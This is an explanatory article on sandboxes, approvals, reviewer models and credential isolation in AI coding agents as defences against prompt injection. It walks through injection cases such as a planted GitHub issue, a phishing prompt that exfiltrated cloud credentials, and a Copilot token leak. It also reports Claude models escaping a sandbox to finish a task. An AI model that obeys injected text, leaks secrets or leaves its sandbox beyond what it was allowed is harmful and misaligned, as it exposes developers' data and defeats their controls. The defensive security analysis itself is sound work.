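# Restricted modes in AI coding agents as a defence against prompt injection and data theft

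## Coding agents, prompt injection and what a restricted mode is

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop to read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. An agent usually has the access rights of the developer who started it, and much of the text it reads was written by strangers, in bug reports, package documentation and comments on code. Anyone who can write that text can try to steer the agent with it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and a common aim is to steal private data. Vendors have responded with restricted modes, settings that limit what an agent can do or add a check before it acts.

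### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that prints the project's README file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

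Codex has a shell tool, which runs commands on the developer's machine, and some built-in tools, which are functions that the agent's own program runs. Users can add more tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer an agent tools or data over a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

The model can only output a request for an action, so the harness or the operating system underneath it can block any request before it is carried out. Most restrictions work this way.

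### Why text from strangers can steer an agent

Prompt injection can enter through the output that tools return. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and Copilot keeps the user's question separate from tool results when it sends a request to the server. But the server then combines these messages into one text for the model, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which describes a 2025 security assessment of Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Developers intend the model to treat the question as an instruction and the tool result as data. In the assessment, however, tool results could mislead even the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, into doing something quite different from what the user had asked.

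Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Both attacks rely on trusted and untrusted text being mixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection can be properly fixed. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can pass a visitor's input in a form that the engine will never interpret as a command. A language model doesn't enforce that separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and training it to favour some passages over others only gives it a preference. David C concludes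 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them.

Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker's text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report. It is direct when an attacker leads the user to type or paste the text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher got an employee to run a prompt from an ordinary-looking email. The prompt contained routine setup steps, along with a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes has little evidence of an attack in such cases, because the user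 supplied the prompt.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, estimated how often attackers try indirect injection on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. They searched about 143 million issues (public bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for text that GitHub does not display to human readers but that an agent still receives. They found 43 attacks, or roughly one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 39 were in issues, and the most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal the agent's secrets. The count is a minimum because it leaves out attacks written in plain view. The average rate also understates the danger to well-known projects, because 19 of the 43 attacks were aimed at repositories belonging to large AI and cloud companies. More than half of the attacks addressed an agent that the project runs, usually one that sorts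 incoming issues. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

### The lethal trifecta

Data exfiltration means moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it. An injected instruction can cause it only if the agent has the means, and Willison calls the necessary combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
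- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate outward

An agent with all three can take in the attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. But the trifecta describes only theft. An agent with no network access can still follow an injected instruction to delete files or write a flaw into the code.

The outward channel for stolen data can be a web request, an image loaded from an attacker's server, or a link shown to the user to click. A single tool can supply all three parts. Willison points to GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that would expose the private material.

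Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug described in a public issue. The issue looks like a normal report but includes an instruction to send a credentials file to an outside address. When the agent calls its issue-reading tool, the harness adds the whole issue to the prompt, including the planted instruction. If the model follows that instruction, its next call reads the credentials file and a later call sends the contents out in a web request. The issue is the untrusted content, the credentials file is the private data, and the web request is the way out. None of these calls is unusual on its own, because agents routinely read issues, open configuration files and contact websites.

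The 2025 assessment of Copilot found a flaw with very nearly this result. If a user asked what an issue said, a GitHub access token could be sent to an outside site without a confirmation prompt. The tool that fetches web pages skipped confirmation for sites on a trusted list, but it checked the list by matching patterns of characters instead of parsing the address, so some outside addresses passed. The VS Code team stopped the tool from using the list, which served a different feature, and made it ask before contacting any new address. A simple browser for previewing local websites also opened outside ones without asking, so the team gave it the same kind of prompt. Both fixes added a check before data could be sent out, but left the model as easy to mislead as before. Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed such leaks this way.

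### Deterministic restrictions and probabilistic checks

The term "restricted mode" covers any setting that limits what an agent can do or requires a check before it acts. It includes the VS Code feature of that name, which stops an unfamiliar project from running tasks automatically and turns off some extensions. What a developer can expect of these settings varies a good deal, depending mainly on whether ordinary software or somebody's judgement decides what the agent may do.

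A deterministic restriction is a limit that ordinary software enforces, whatever the model decides. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the operating system stops Codex from accessing the network or writing outside its workspace, the project folder it is meant to work in. In the example of the planted issue, the web request would fail even if the model were completely fooled. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) aims to take this idea further. Inside a typical sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can read, write and contact), an agent can act on anything it can name. The paper's system, CapScope, blocks each request unless the agent making it already holds a specific permission for it. This approach is attractive because it works even if nobody recognises the malicious text.

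A probabilistic check is a judgement, by a person or a model, that catches some harmful actions and misses others. Examples include a person clicking "allow" and a reviewer model, which is a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in the user's place. A model's own trained resistance to injection is also probabilistic. Security engineers worry about the attacks that get through. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 tries and could adapt. Willison criticises products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

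Deterministic rules also have weaknesses. They handle context poorly. Sending code to a repository may be routine or a serious leak, depending on who can read that repository, and a rule that blocks all such transfers would stop ordinary work. Rules can also be wrong. The trusted-site check in VS Code was deterministic, and it let the wrong addresses through every time. Finally, rules cover only what their authors thought of. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex applies to the shell tool, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

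Most products mix the two. Codex asks for approval when a command needs the network or an edit falls outside the workspace, so protection then depends on the approval decision rather than a hard limit. Written instructions to the model, such as "never send credentials anywhere", are also probabilistic, however firmly worded. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* states, "Instructions guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary."

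### What each limit removes

| What the mode limits | Typical form | Part of the trifecta it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Files and commands | The operating system refuses access outside the workspace | Private data, if the limit covers reading; a limit on writing alone removes nothing |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens stay outside the agent's environment | The private data that attackers most often want |
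| Network | An allowlist: the agent can reach listed destinations, and everything else fails or needs approval | Outward communication, except through the listed destinations |
| Project configuration | A downloaded project cannot start programs until the user trusts it | None outright; untrusted content loses one way to act, but the agent can still read it |
| Approvals | A person or a reviewer model decides before an action runs | None; all three parts remain, with a check on their use |
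| Whole features | Live browsing or outside connections are off | Whichever part the feature supplied, most often outward communication |

The first row is easy to misunderstand. The sandbox that Anthropic built for Claude Code lets the agent read files and write inside the workspace, and denies network access by default. The agent may therefore still be able to read a credentials file elsewhere on the disk, and in the example of the planted issue, the network limit is what protects the developer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that the network limit also depends on the file limits, because an agent free to change any file could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

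No row removes all untrusted content, because a coding agent that could read nothing written by strangers could not read the bug report or most of the packages its project depends on. The remaining options are to restrict the agent's access to private data or its ability to send data out. Willison (2026) considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. This seems somewhat optimistic for a coding agent, which needs a network to install packages and look up documentation, but most vendors have taken this approach.

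### From approving every action to reviewer models

Claude Code launched with a very simple defence. The agent could read freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic says that within weeks users were paying less attention to these permission requests.

Operating-system sandboxes followed in 2025. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex on 16 April with a prompt that described a sandboxed workspace (Willison, 2025). On a Mac, Codex used a sandboxing program that Apple already shipped with the system. Claude Code gained its own sandbox later that year. Anthropic presented it as improving convenience as much as security, because an agent inside firm limits can work with far fewer interruptions.

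OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The mode is a single optional switch that turns off or limits the ChatGPT features an attacker could use to extract data. It was available first on business plans and reached personal accounts in June. The same announcement introduced a warning label for the Codex setting that grants network access. Willison liked the design but inferred that if ChatGPT needs such a mode, its default settings presumably do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

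Reviewer models arrived in the same year. OpenAI released one for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that decides whether to allow actions that cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

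Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the company should have called the August announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". That is a strong claim for a probabilistic check that leaves all three parts of the trifecta in place: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is more careful, saying that a system relying on classification does not eliminate risk. Willison, who had predicted a disaster with coding agents for 2026, wrote that he would love to be wrong but wanted more independent confirmation first.

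## Limits on files and commands enforced by the operating system

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) can all run shell commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Each also has ways to run commands outside the sandbox, and a developer's protection depends largely on those exceptions.

### One command, from request to refusal

Suppose the agent's model outputs a request to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The harness turns the developer's settings into a policy that specifies which folders the command can read and change and whether it can use the network. The harness then launches the command with this policy attached.

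From that point the kernel enforces the policy. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs have to go through it to open a file or a network connection. If the tests save a report in the project folder, the kernel allows the write. If they try to change a file elsewhere in the developer's home directory, the kernel returns an error such as "Operation not permitted". The harness adds the error to the prompt like any other output, and the model can try another approach.

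`npm test` normally starts several other programs. These child processes inherit the sandbox policy and pass it on to any processes they start, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Without inheritance, a sandbox would offer little protection, because a harmless-looking command could launch a script that did the damage. Rules based only on a command's text have this weakness. Anthropic notes that Claude Code evaluates its permission rules before a command runs, whereas the sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

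### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and the Windows problem

On a Mac, all three products use Seatbelt, a sandboxing facility built into macOS. Apple introduced it in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome and other important programs still depend on it, according to Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, an account of Cursor's design. A Seatbelt profile is a list of rules in a special policy language. One rule in Cursor's profile denies every write to the folder that holds a project's Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. The Cursor team considered three alternatives, but Apple's App Sandbox would have required signing every program the agent might run, containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

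Linux has no single equivalent. Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, an open-source program that needs no administrator rights and starts a command with a restricted view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only or missing. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel). In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is optional. Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files. Betts and colleagues chose this combination because no existing open-source tool could hide the files that a project lists in its `.cursorignore`. Finding those files and covering them with unreadable copies is the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox.

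Sometimes the sandbox can't start. Ubuntu 24.04 and later, for instance, block a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs unless the user changes a setting. Codex shows a warning when this happens. By default, Claude Code carries on without a sandbox, though a setting makes it exit instead. Carrying on seems a poor default for a security feature, since a developer who has switched the sandbox on can end up working without it.

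OpenAI had the most trouble with Windows. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give Codex full access. Wiesen's team considered and rejected three existing Windows features. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, which isn't true of a coding agent. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut the agent off from the developer's real files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. Integrity labels, which stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files, would have let every low-trust program on the computer change the project folder.

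OpenAI therefore built its own Windows sandbox for Codex. Windows allows a program to create an artificial security identity that belongs to no real user. Codex gives this identity permission to write in the workspace, then launches each command so that Windows allows a write only if both the user and the artificial identity have permission. This worked well for files, but the prototype could restrict network access only by setting environment variables that pointed common tools at a dead address, and a program that ignored them could still connect. In the current version, Codex creates a separate Windows user to run commands, and firewall rules can target that user. Setting this up requires administrator rights, so OpenAI keeps a version based on the developer's own account as a fallback. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's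 Linux environment for Windows.

### Codex's sandbox modes and approval policies

Codex has separate settings for what a command can do (the sandbox mode) and when Codex asks for approval (the approval policy). OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common approval policies. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a known-safe set. Under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under `never`, it doesn't ask.

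| Sandbox mode | `untrusted` | `on-request` | `never` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Runs known-safe reading commands; asks before anything else | Reads files and answers questions; asks before editing, running commands or using the network | Reads only |
| `workspace-write` | Reads and edits files in the workspace; asks before commands outside the known-safe set | Reads, edits and runs commands in the workspace; asks before editing elsewhere or using the network | Works inside the same limits; anything beyond them fails |
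| `danger-full-access` | No sandbox; asks before commands outside the known-safe set | No sandbox, so no boundary to trigger a request | No sandbox and no approvals |

OpenAI pairs full access with `never`, and the other two entries in the bottom row follow from the policies' general definitions. Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control and `read-only` for other folders, presumably because a developer without version control can't easily undo a bad edit.

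The effect of `never` depends on the mode. It removes the last check in `danger-full-access`, but in `read-only` or `workspace-write` it is arguably the strictest of the three policies, because nobody can approve an exception, even when they are tired, hurried or fooled.

A newer system, still in beta, replaces the modes with named profiles that combine file and network rules. A profile can make the workspace writable and still deny access to every `.env` file, where projects often keep secrets. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that the two systems don't combine. If an older sandbox mode appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses that mode and ignores the profile, including any rule that blocks access to `.env` files.

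### What each product allows by default

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have the same defaults for writing files but differ in most of their other defaults. The entries for Cursor come from its *Run Modes*, which describes the product as of autumn 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| Commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer, except files the project hides |
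| Commands can change | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Commands can reach | Nothing until someone approves a site | Nothing until someone approves | A built-in list of package registries and similar sites |

The first row is probably the most important, because a developer who installs Claude Code and never opens its sandbox settings gets approvals or a reviewer model but no kernel-enforced limit on commands. Google's Gemini CLI and xAI's Grok Build also have native sandboxes. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) groups these with the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex, as ones that rely on the host's kernel or a language runtime rather than a virtual machine.

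Letting agents read files widely is a deliberate compromise, because compilers and package managers look for files all over a computer. In October 2026, Cursor added a stricter option that requires the user's approval before the agent reads anything outside the project, except listed folders and the system files that common tools need.

All three products also block writes to certain files inside the project folder. Codex makes `.git` and its own `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. Claude Code protects more, including its settings files, Git hooks and shell startup files. A command that could edit these files could grant itself more permissions, or plant a program that runs later without a sandbox. Claude Code has no way to exempt just one of these paths, so a developer who needs to change one from a sandboxed command has to turn off file isolation altogether.

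### When a command needs more than the sandbox allows

Many ordinary tools fail in a sandbox. Docker, which packages programs into containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect from inside it either, and on a Mac some command-line tools can't verify secure connections. Vendors therefore provide ways to run commands outside the sandbox.

In Claude Code, the model can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the retry needs approval from the user or a reviewer model, or runs without approval if permissions are bypassed. If a developer has already allowed a certain kind of command, Claude Code also retries it unsandboxed without asking, though the developer may have meant only to avoid repeated prompts for a routine command. Cursor sends reruns outside its sandbox to a classifier, and Codex uses rules to allow, forbid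 or ask about commands based on how they begin.

Developers can also list commands that should always run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic warns that a short entry can exempt a lot of activity from the sandbox. If a listed command runs a script from the project folder, Claude can edit the script first, and the script then runs with the developer's full access.

A setting called strict sandbox mode turns off the retries. For a time, a fault let a project's settings file turn them back on for a user who had disabled them. Since version 2.1.285, the user's decision to disable them overrides the project's settings.

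All of these exits depend on a program that runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access and takes requests from the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of containment that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that program to run something unsandboxed. The kernel then has no policy to enforce on what it runs.

Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. Cursor's engineers at first had the opposite problem: their agents kept repeating blocked commands. They changed the error output to name the limit responsible and, in some cases, to recommend that the agent ask for more access. Scores on Cursor's internal benchmark then improved significantly. However, the change probably makes requests to leave the sandbox a normal part of the agent's work, so a malicious request stands out less.

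### Virtual machines and the move out of one

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program inside it never calls the real computer's kernel directly. Anthropic used one for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Its users were less likely than developers to know whether a shell command was safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval.

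In the original design, the entire agent ran inside the machine, including the loop that calls the model. It could access only the user's chosen workspace and a Claude settings folder, and login credentials stayed outside. No process outside the machine could decide to run a command without the boundary, so there was, in Anthropic's words, "no component with the authority to grant an exception". Even a completely compromised agent could damage only those folders, at least until the user connected it to other services.

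A shared folder can contain a symbolic link, which points to a file somewhere else. A program that checks the link's location without following it will approve access to a file outside the folder. Anthropic advises following links first and then checking the location they lead to. Cowork can also share a folder as read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them.

Under the sealed design, Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine failed to start, and couldn't even help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It also moved out local MCP servers, which run on the user's own computer. They had been hard to audit, they tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to talk to local programs such as databases.

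Anthropic considers the security impact of moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That reasoning is fair for the code, but the original guarantee was stronger because there was no outside process for an attacker to manipulate. The local MCP servers are a bigger concession. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

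A virtual machine also prevents monitoring from outside. Companies often run security software that tracks every program on an employee's computer, but that software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. As a workaround, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What a shell sandbox doesn't cover

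Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. Several other parts of the product run outside it:

- The built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. A sandbox setting that stops commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool.
- Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code itself runs at set points in its work, have the developer's full access.
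- Local MCP servers have full access too, as do language servers, the background programs that analyse code for an editor.

Products differ in what their sandboxes cover, so a developer who knows only that a product has a sandbox does not know much about what its agent can do. The Codex sandbox applies to built-in file operations and commands, but not to MCP servers. Cursor's read setting covers the agent's own file tools and sandboxed commands. The code editor Zed sandboxes its own agent, but not its extensions, its language servers or agents from other companies.

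Permission rules can restrict the tools that the operating system's limits don't cover, but the program that applies these rules also handles text from strangers. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, criticised this arrangement in four general-purpose agents, whose file-access checks ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input. They excluded coding agents because vendors control those more tightly, but a check inside the agent's program is still easier to undermine than one in the kernel.

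The remedy is to run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, so that one boundary covers its tools, hooks and local servers. Anything else inside that boundary can still be exposed. OpenAI warns that if a developer runs Codex with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything the container holds, including Codex's own credentials.

### The cost in speed and interruptions

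Developers often avoid sandboxes because they expect trouble, and two research systems from 2026 address different parts of this problem. One of them, Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026), is a Linux sandbox for agents that run many short commands. The kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules known in advance, such as "this folder is read-only". A small supervising program checks what depends on a command's behaviour, such as whether it can contact a particular address. Where neither can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the action. It won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12, whereas Claude Code by default runs commands unprotected when its sandbox can't start.

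Sandlock also lets a developer split a task into stages with different limits. One stage might read private data without network access and pass its output to another that can't open the original files. Wang and Zheng intend this to keep the three parts of the lethal trifecta separate, but they note that a compromised stage can still influence the next one through the text it passes on.

On one ordinary computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long to run the same command. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within normal variation. Sending network messages through the supervisor increased the round trip from 20 microseconds to 55, a negligible delay next to a call to a language model. Wang and Zheng estimate that bubblewrap takes about 30 milliseconds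 to start and Docker without administrator rights about 300. At sixty commands a minute, startup would take under two seconds of each minute with bubblewrap and about eighteen with Docker. Speed is therefore a weak argument against the sandboxes that Claude Code and Codex already use on Linux.

The safety evidence for Sandlock is more limited. It passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, but these tested whether the rules worked as written and didn't include attempts to break out. Wang and Zheng still recommend a small virtual machine where hostile users share a computer.

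SideKernel, which Prasakis published in October 2026, is a virtual machine of that kind for Macs. It automatically opens the current folder inside the machine and asks the user before bringing in any other file. A small program outside the machine adds the agent's login to its requests, so the credentials stay outside it after the first login. When a program in the machine opens a network port, SideKernel makes the port available on the Mac without asking, which Prasakis lists as an accepted risk.

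Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents before building it. Only 26 were using an isolation environment. Another 35 never had, and 21 of those had never considered it. The sample came from Prasakis's own professional and university circles and leaned heavily towards security specialists, so general use may well be lower. But seven of the 35 thought the sandbox built into their agent was enough, so some of those who had never used an isolation environment may still have had protection. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about networking, eight about having to set up their tools again, and only four about the sandbox being slow.

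SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of features related to these complaints, such as whether installed packages survive a restart. Docker Sandboxes, a commercial rival, also passed 19, and three other products passed 12 each. Prasakis, who designed SideKernel, also designed and scored the tests, which measure convenience, not resistance to attack. SideKernel has had no formal security review, and Prasakis reports no measurements of its speed.

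Sandboxes can also save time by reducing interruptions. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use of Claude Code. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither figure measures security, since a product could remove every prompt by allowing everything. But people who have fewer prompts to answer may take more care over each one.

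### The planted issue inside a sandbox

In the planted-issue example, a command can read the credentials file under the default sandbox settings of Claude Code or Codex, but the command that sends it out fails or waits for approval. The secret has not reached the attacker yet, but it is now in the agent's prompt, and any later action could leak it.

If the agent tries to post the secret through a GitHub MCP server instead, the shell sandbox has no effect, because the server runs outside it. If the planted instruction tells the agent to change the developer's shell startup files, the kernel blocks the write. But if it tells the agent to add a few lines to the project's build script, the kernel allows the edit, because editing the project is the agent's job. If the developer doesn't notice the added lines and later runs the script in an ordinary terminal, it runs outside the sandbox with the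 developer's full access.

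## Keeping credentials and private files away from the agent

Stopping an agent from writing to files does not protect secrets, because it can copy a password without changing any file. Once the agent has read the password, keeping it secret depends on limits on outgoing traffic. In describing its phishing exercise, Anthropic names only two defences that work in such a case: limits on outgoing traffic, and file boundaries that keep credentials out of the agent's reach.

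### What agents can read by default

Claude Code and Codex have wide read access by default, including to credential files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so it can read folders such as `~/.ssh`, where developers keep the keys for logging in to other computers. Unless the developer turns on a stricter setting, it also runs simple reading commands such as `cat` and `grep` without asking the user, although in auto mode the reviewer model may check them.

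| Product | What commands can read by default | Private files out of reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Almost the whole computer | No credential files |
| Codex on the developer's computer | Almost the whole computer | No credential files |
| Cursor | Almost the whole computer | Files that the project lists in `.cursorignore` |
| Codex cloud | The project, and anything that setup left in the container | Everything on the developer's own computer |
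| Claude Cowork | The folders the user shares and a Claude settings folder | Everything else on the computer |

Anthropic warns that a `.claudeignore` file has no effect in Claude Code, though someone switching from Cursor might expect it to work like Cursor's ignore file.

### Rules that block reading

The simplest remedy is a rule that denies access to particular files, and Claude Code has two kinds. The `denyRead` sandbox rule applies only to shell commands. A permission rule such as `Read(./.env)` blocks the built-in file tools and any command that Claude Code recognises as reading the file, such as `cat`. On its own, the permission rule can't stop a Python script that opens the file itself. But when the sandbox is on, Claude Code copies permission rules into the sandbox's policy, and the kernel enforces them on scripts too. A permission rule with the sandbox on is therefore the better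 choice for most secrets.

A list of denied files protects only what the developer remembered to include. Denying the whole home folder and then reopening the project is safer, but developers often keep programming tools in the home folder too. The development team makandra published such settings in *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* and had to reopen the folders that hold its language and test tools. The same settings run `git` outside the sandbox, where the block on reading doesn't apply. Claude Code now has a single setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading home folders and mounted drives, and stops the built-in file tools from reading outside the working folders.

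In Codex, a permission profile can deny access to the whole disk except the workspace and the system folders that common tools need. If a profile denies files by pattern, as with the rule for `.env` files, Codex on Linux and Windows searches for matching files before the sandbox starts. OpenAI notes that the developer may have to limit how many folder levels it searches. A secret stored below that depth or created after the search would presumably stay readable.

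Blocking reads also breaks legitimate work. If a rule hides `~/.ssh`, for example, Git can't use the key files there to log in to a code server.

### Sharing only selected folders

A virtual machine starts with none of the user's files, so it can avoid the problem of listing every secret. In Claude Cowork, the user chooses which folders to mount, or attach to the machine's file system. The user can make each folder read-only, read-write or read-write without deletion. This choice can limit the damage an agent does, but it doesn't prevent theft, because the agent can read everything in the folder under all three settings. An agent that can edit files but not delete them can presumably still overwrite their contents. In its secure deployment advice, Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, and suggests copying over only the source files the agent needs.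 Companies can also restrict which folders employees may share with Cowork.

A shared folder can still expose the user's keys if it contains a symbolic link to `~/.ssh` and the program that checks paths approves the link without following it. Claude Code's file tools check both the path the agent requested and the location it leads to. A rule that allows access applies only if both match, while a rule that denies access applies if either does. Someone could change a link after the check but before the file is opened, so the tools also confirm on opening that the path still leads to the approved location.

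### Removing secrets before the agent starts

Developers often store passwords and keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. An agent launched from a developer's terminal inherits these values and may pass them to every command it runs. Codex has a filter that gives commands only a core set of variables, or none. As Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Secrets Defence*, the filter doesn't stop Codex from reading the same secret from a `.env` file. Claude Code can remove chosen variables before each sandboxed command, or strip credentials from every program it starts.

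Vaughan recommends removing readable secrets from the project folder and describes a tool, agent-env, that loads them into memory and passes them to the agent's process as environment variables. This removes the file, but the agent's process now holds the secrets, so the developer still needs the filter. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a secret placed in the environment remains exposed to code the agent writes, even if it came from a secure store.

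Codex cloud, which runs tasks in containers on OpenAI's servers, makes secrets available to a setup script but not to the agent. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first puts the project's code in a container and runs the setup script, which has internet access and can use secrets, for instance to download private packages. Codex then removes the secrets from the environment and starts the agent, by default without internet access. If the agent reads an injected instruction, there are no secrets in the environment for it to reveal.

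The protection is easy to undo by accident. Codex cloud also offers ordinary environment variables, which last for the whole task, so the agent can see any key entered there. Codex removes secrets from the environment but not from files where the setup script has saved them. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a developer whose project depends on private packages describes writing a GitHub token into Git's settings during setup. Git keeps those settings in a file, so the agent could read the token unless the script deleted it. Codex may also reuse the prepared container for up to 12 hours and, on business plans, share it among everyone with access to that environment, so several people's agents could read a forgotten token.

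Removing secrets also prevents the agent from doing work that needs them later. In another thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer had a Python program that called several language models as it ran, so it needed their keys throughout the task. A developer in this position has to expose the keys as ordinary variables, leave that part of the program untested, or find a way for the agent to use a key without seeing it.

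### Tokens with short lives and narrow rights

An agent that has to log in to a service can use a weaker credential than the user's own. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and gives the virtual machine a new token for each session. The token carries fewer rights than the user's login, and revoking it doesn't affect that login.

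An attacker who steals a session token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it, but only for what it permits. OpenAI relies on limited permissions for agents that run on a customer's own machines. The agent's code can read the key that links the machine to OpenAI, but the key can't authorise anything else. Claude Code's Remote Control feature, which lets users steer a session on their own computer from a web browser, divides access among several short-lived credentials. In its cloud sessions, Anthropic lets Claude push code only to the branch it is working on.

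OpenAI cautions that deleting a token from its credential store, called a vault, neither revokes the token with the service that issued it nor stops a running session. A developer who suspects theft has to revoke the token and stop the session separately.

### Proxies that add the credential

The strongest option is to let the agent use a credential without giving it the real value. This requires a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on the sandbox's network requests. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker Sandboxes keeps the real key on the host, and programs in the sandbox have access only to a placeholder, which is what the agent gets if it prints the variable that should contain the key. When a command sends a request to GitHub, for instance, the proxy recognises the destination, inserts the real key and forwards the request.

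Claude Code offers a similar feature called masking, and OpenAI's vaults do the same for agents it hosts. A developer can specify which sites may receive each key. OpenAI keeps this list separate from the list of sites that the sandbox may contact. In Claude Code, if a developer doesn't specify any sites for a masked key, the proxy may send it to every site on the allowlist, which seems too permissive a default. Claude Code does at least ignore masking rules in a project's own settings, since a malicious project could otherwise choose where the real key goes.

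The proxy has to decrypt web traffic, insert the key and encrypt the request again, so programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's security certificate. If decryption is off in Claude Code, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the key stays safe. A mistake in masking a file can be more serious, because the secret itself may be exposed. The developer can give Claude Code a pattern that identifies the secret part of the file, but if the pattern matches nothing, sandboxed commands can by default read the real file. Anthropic advises blocking the whole file if the pattern might not match. On a Mac, Claude Code can't mask files and blocks them instead.

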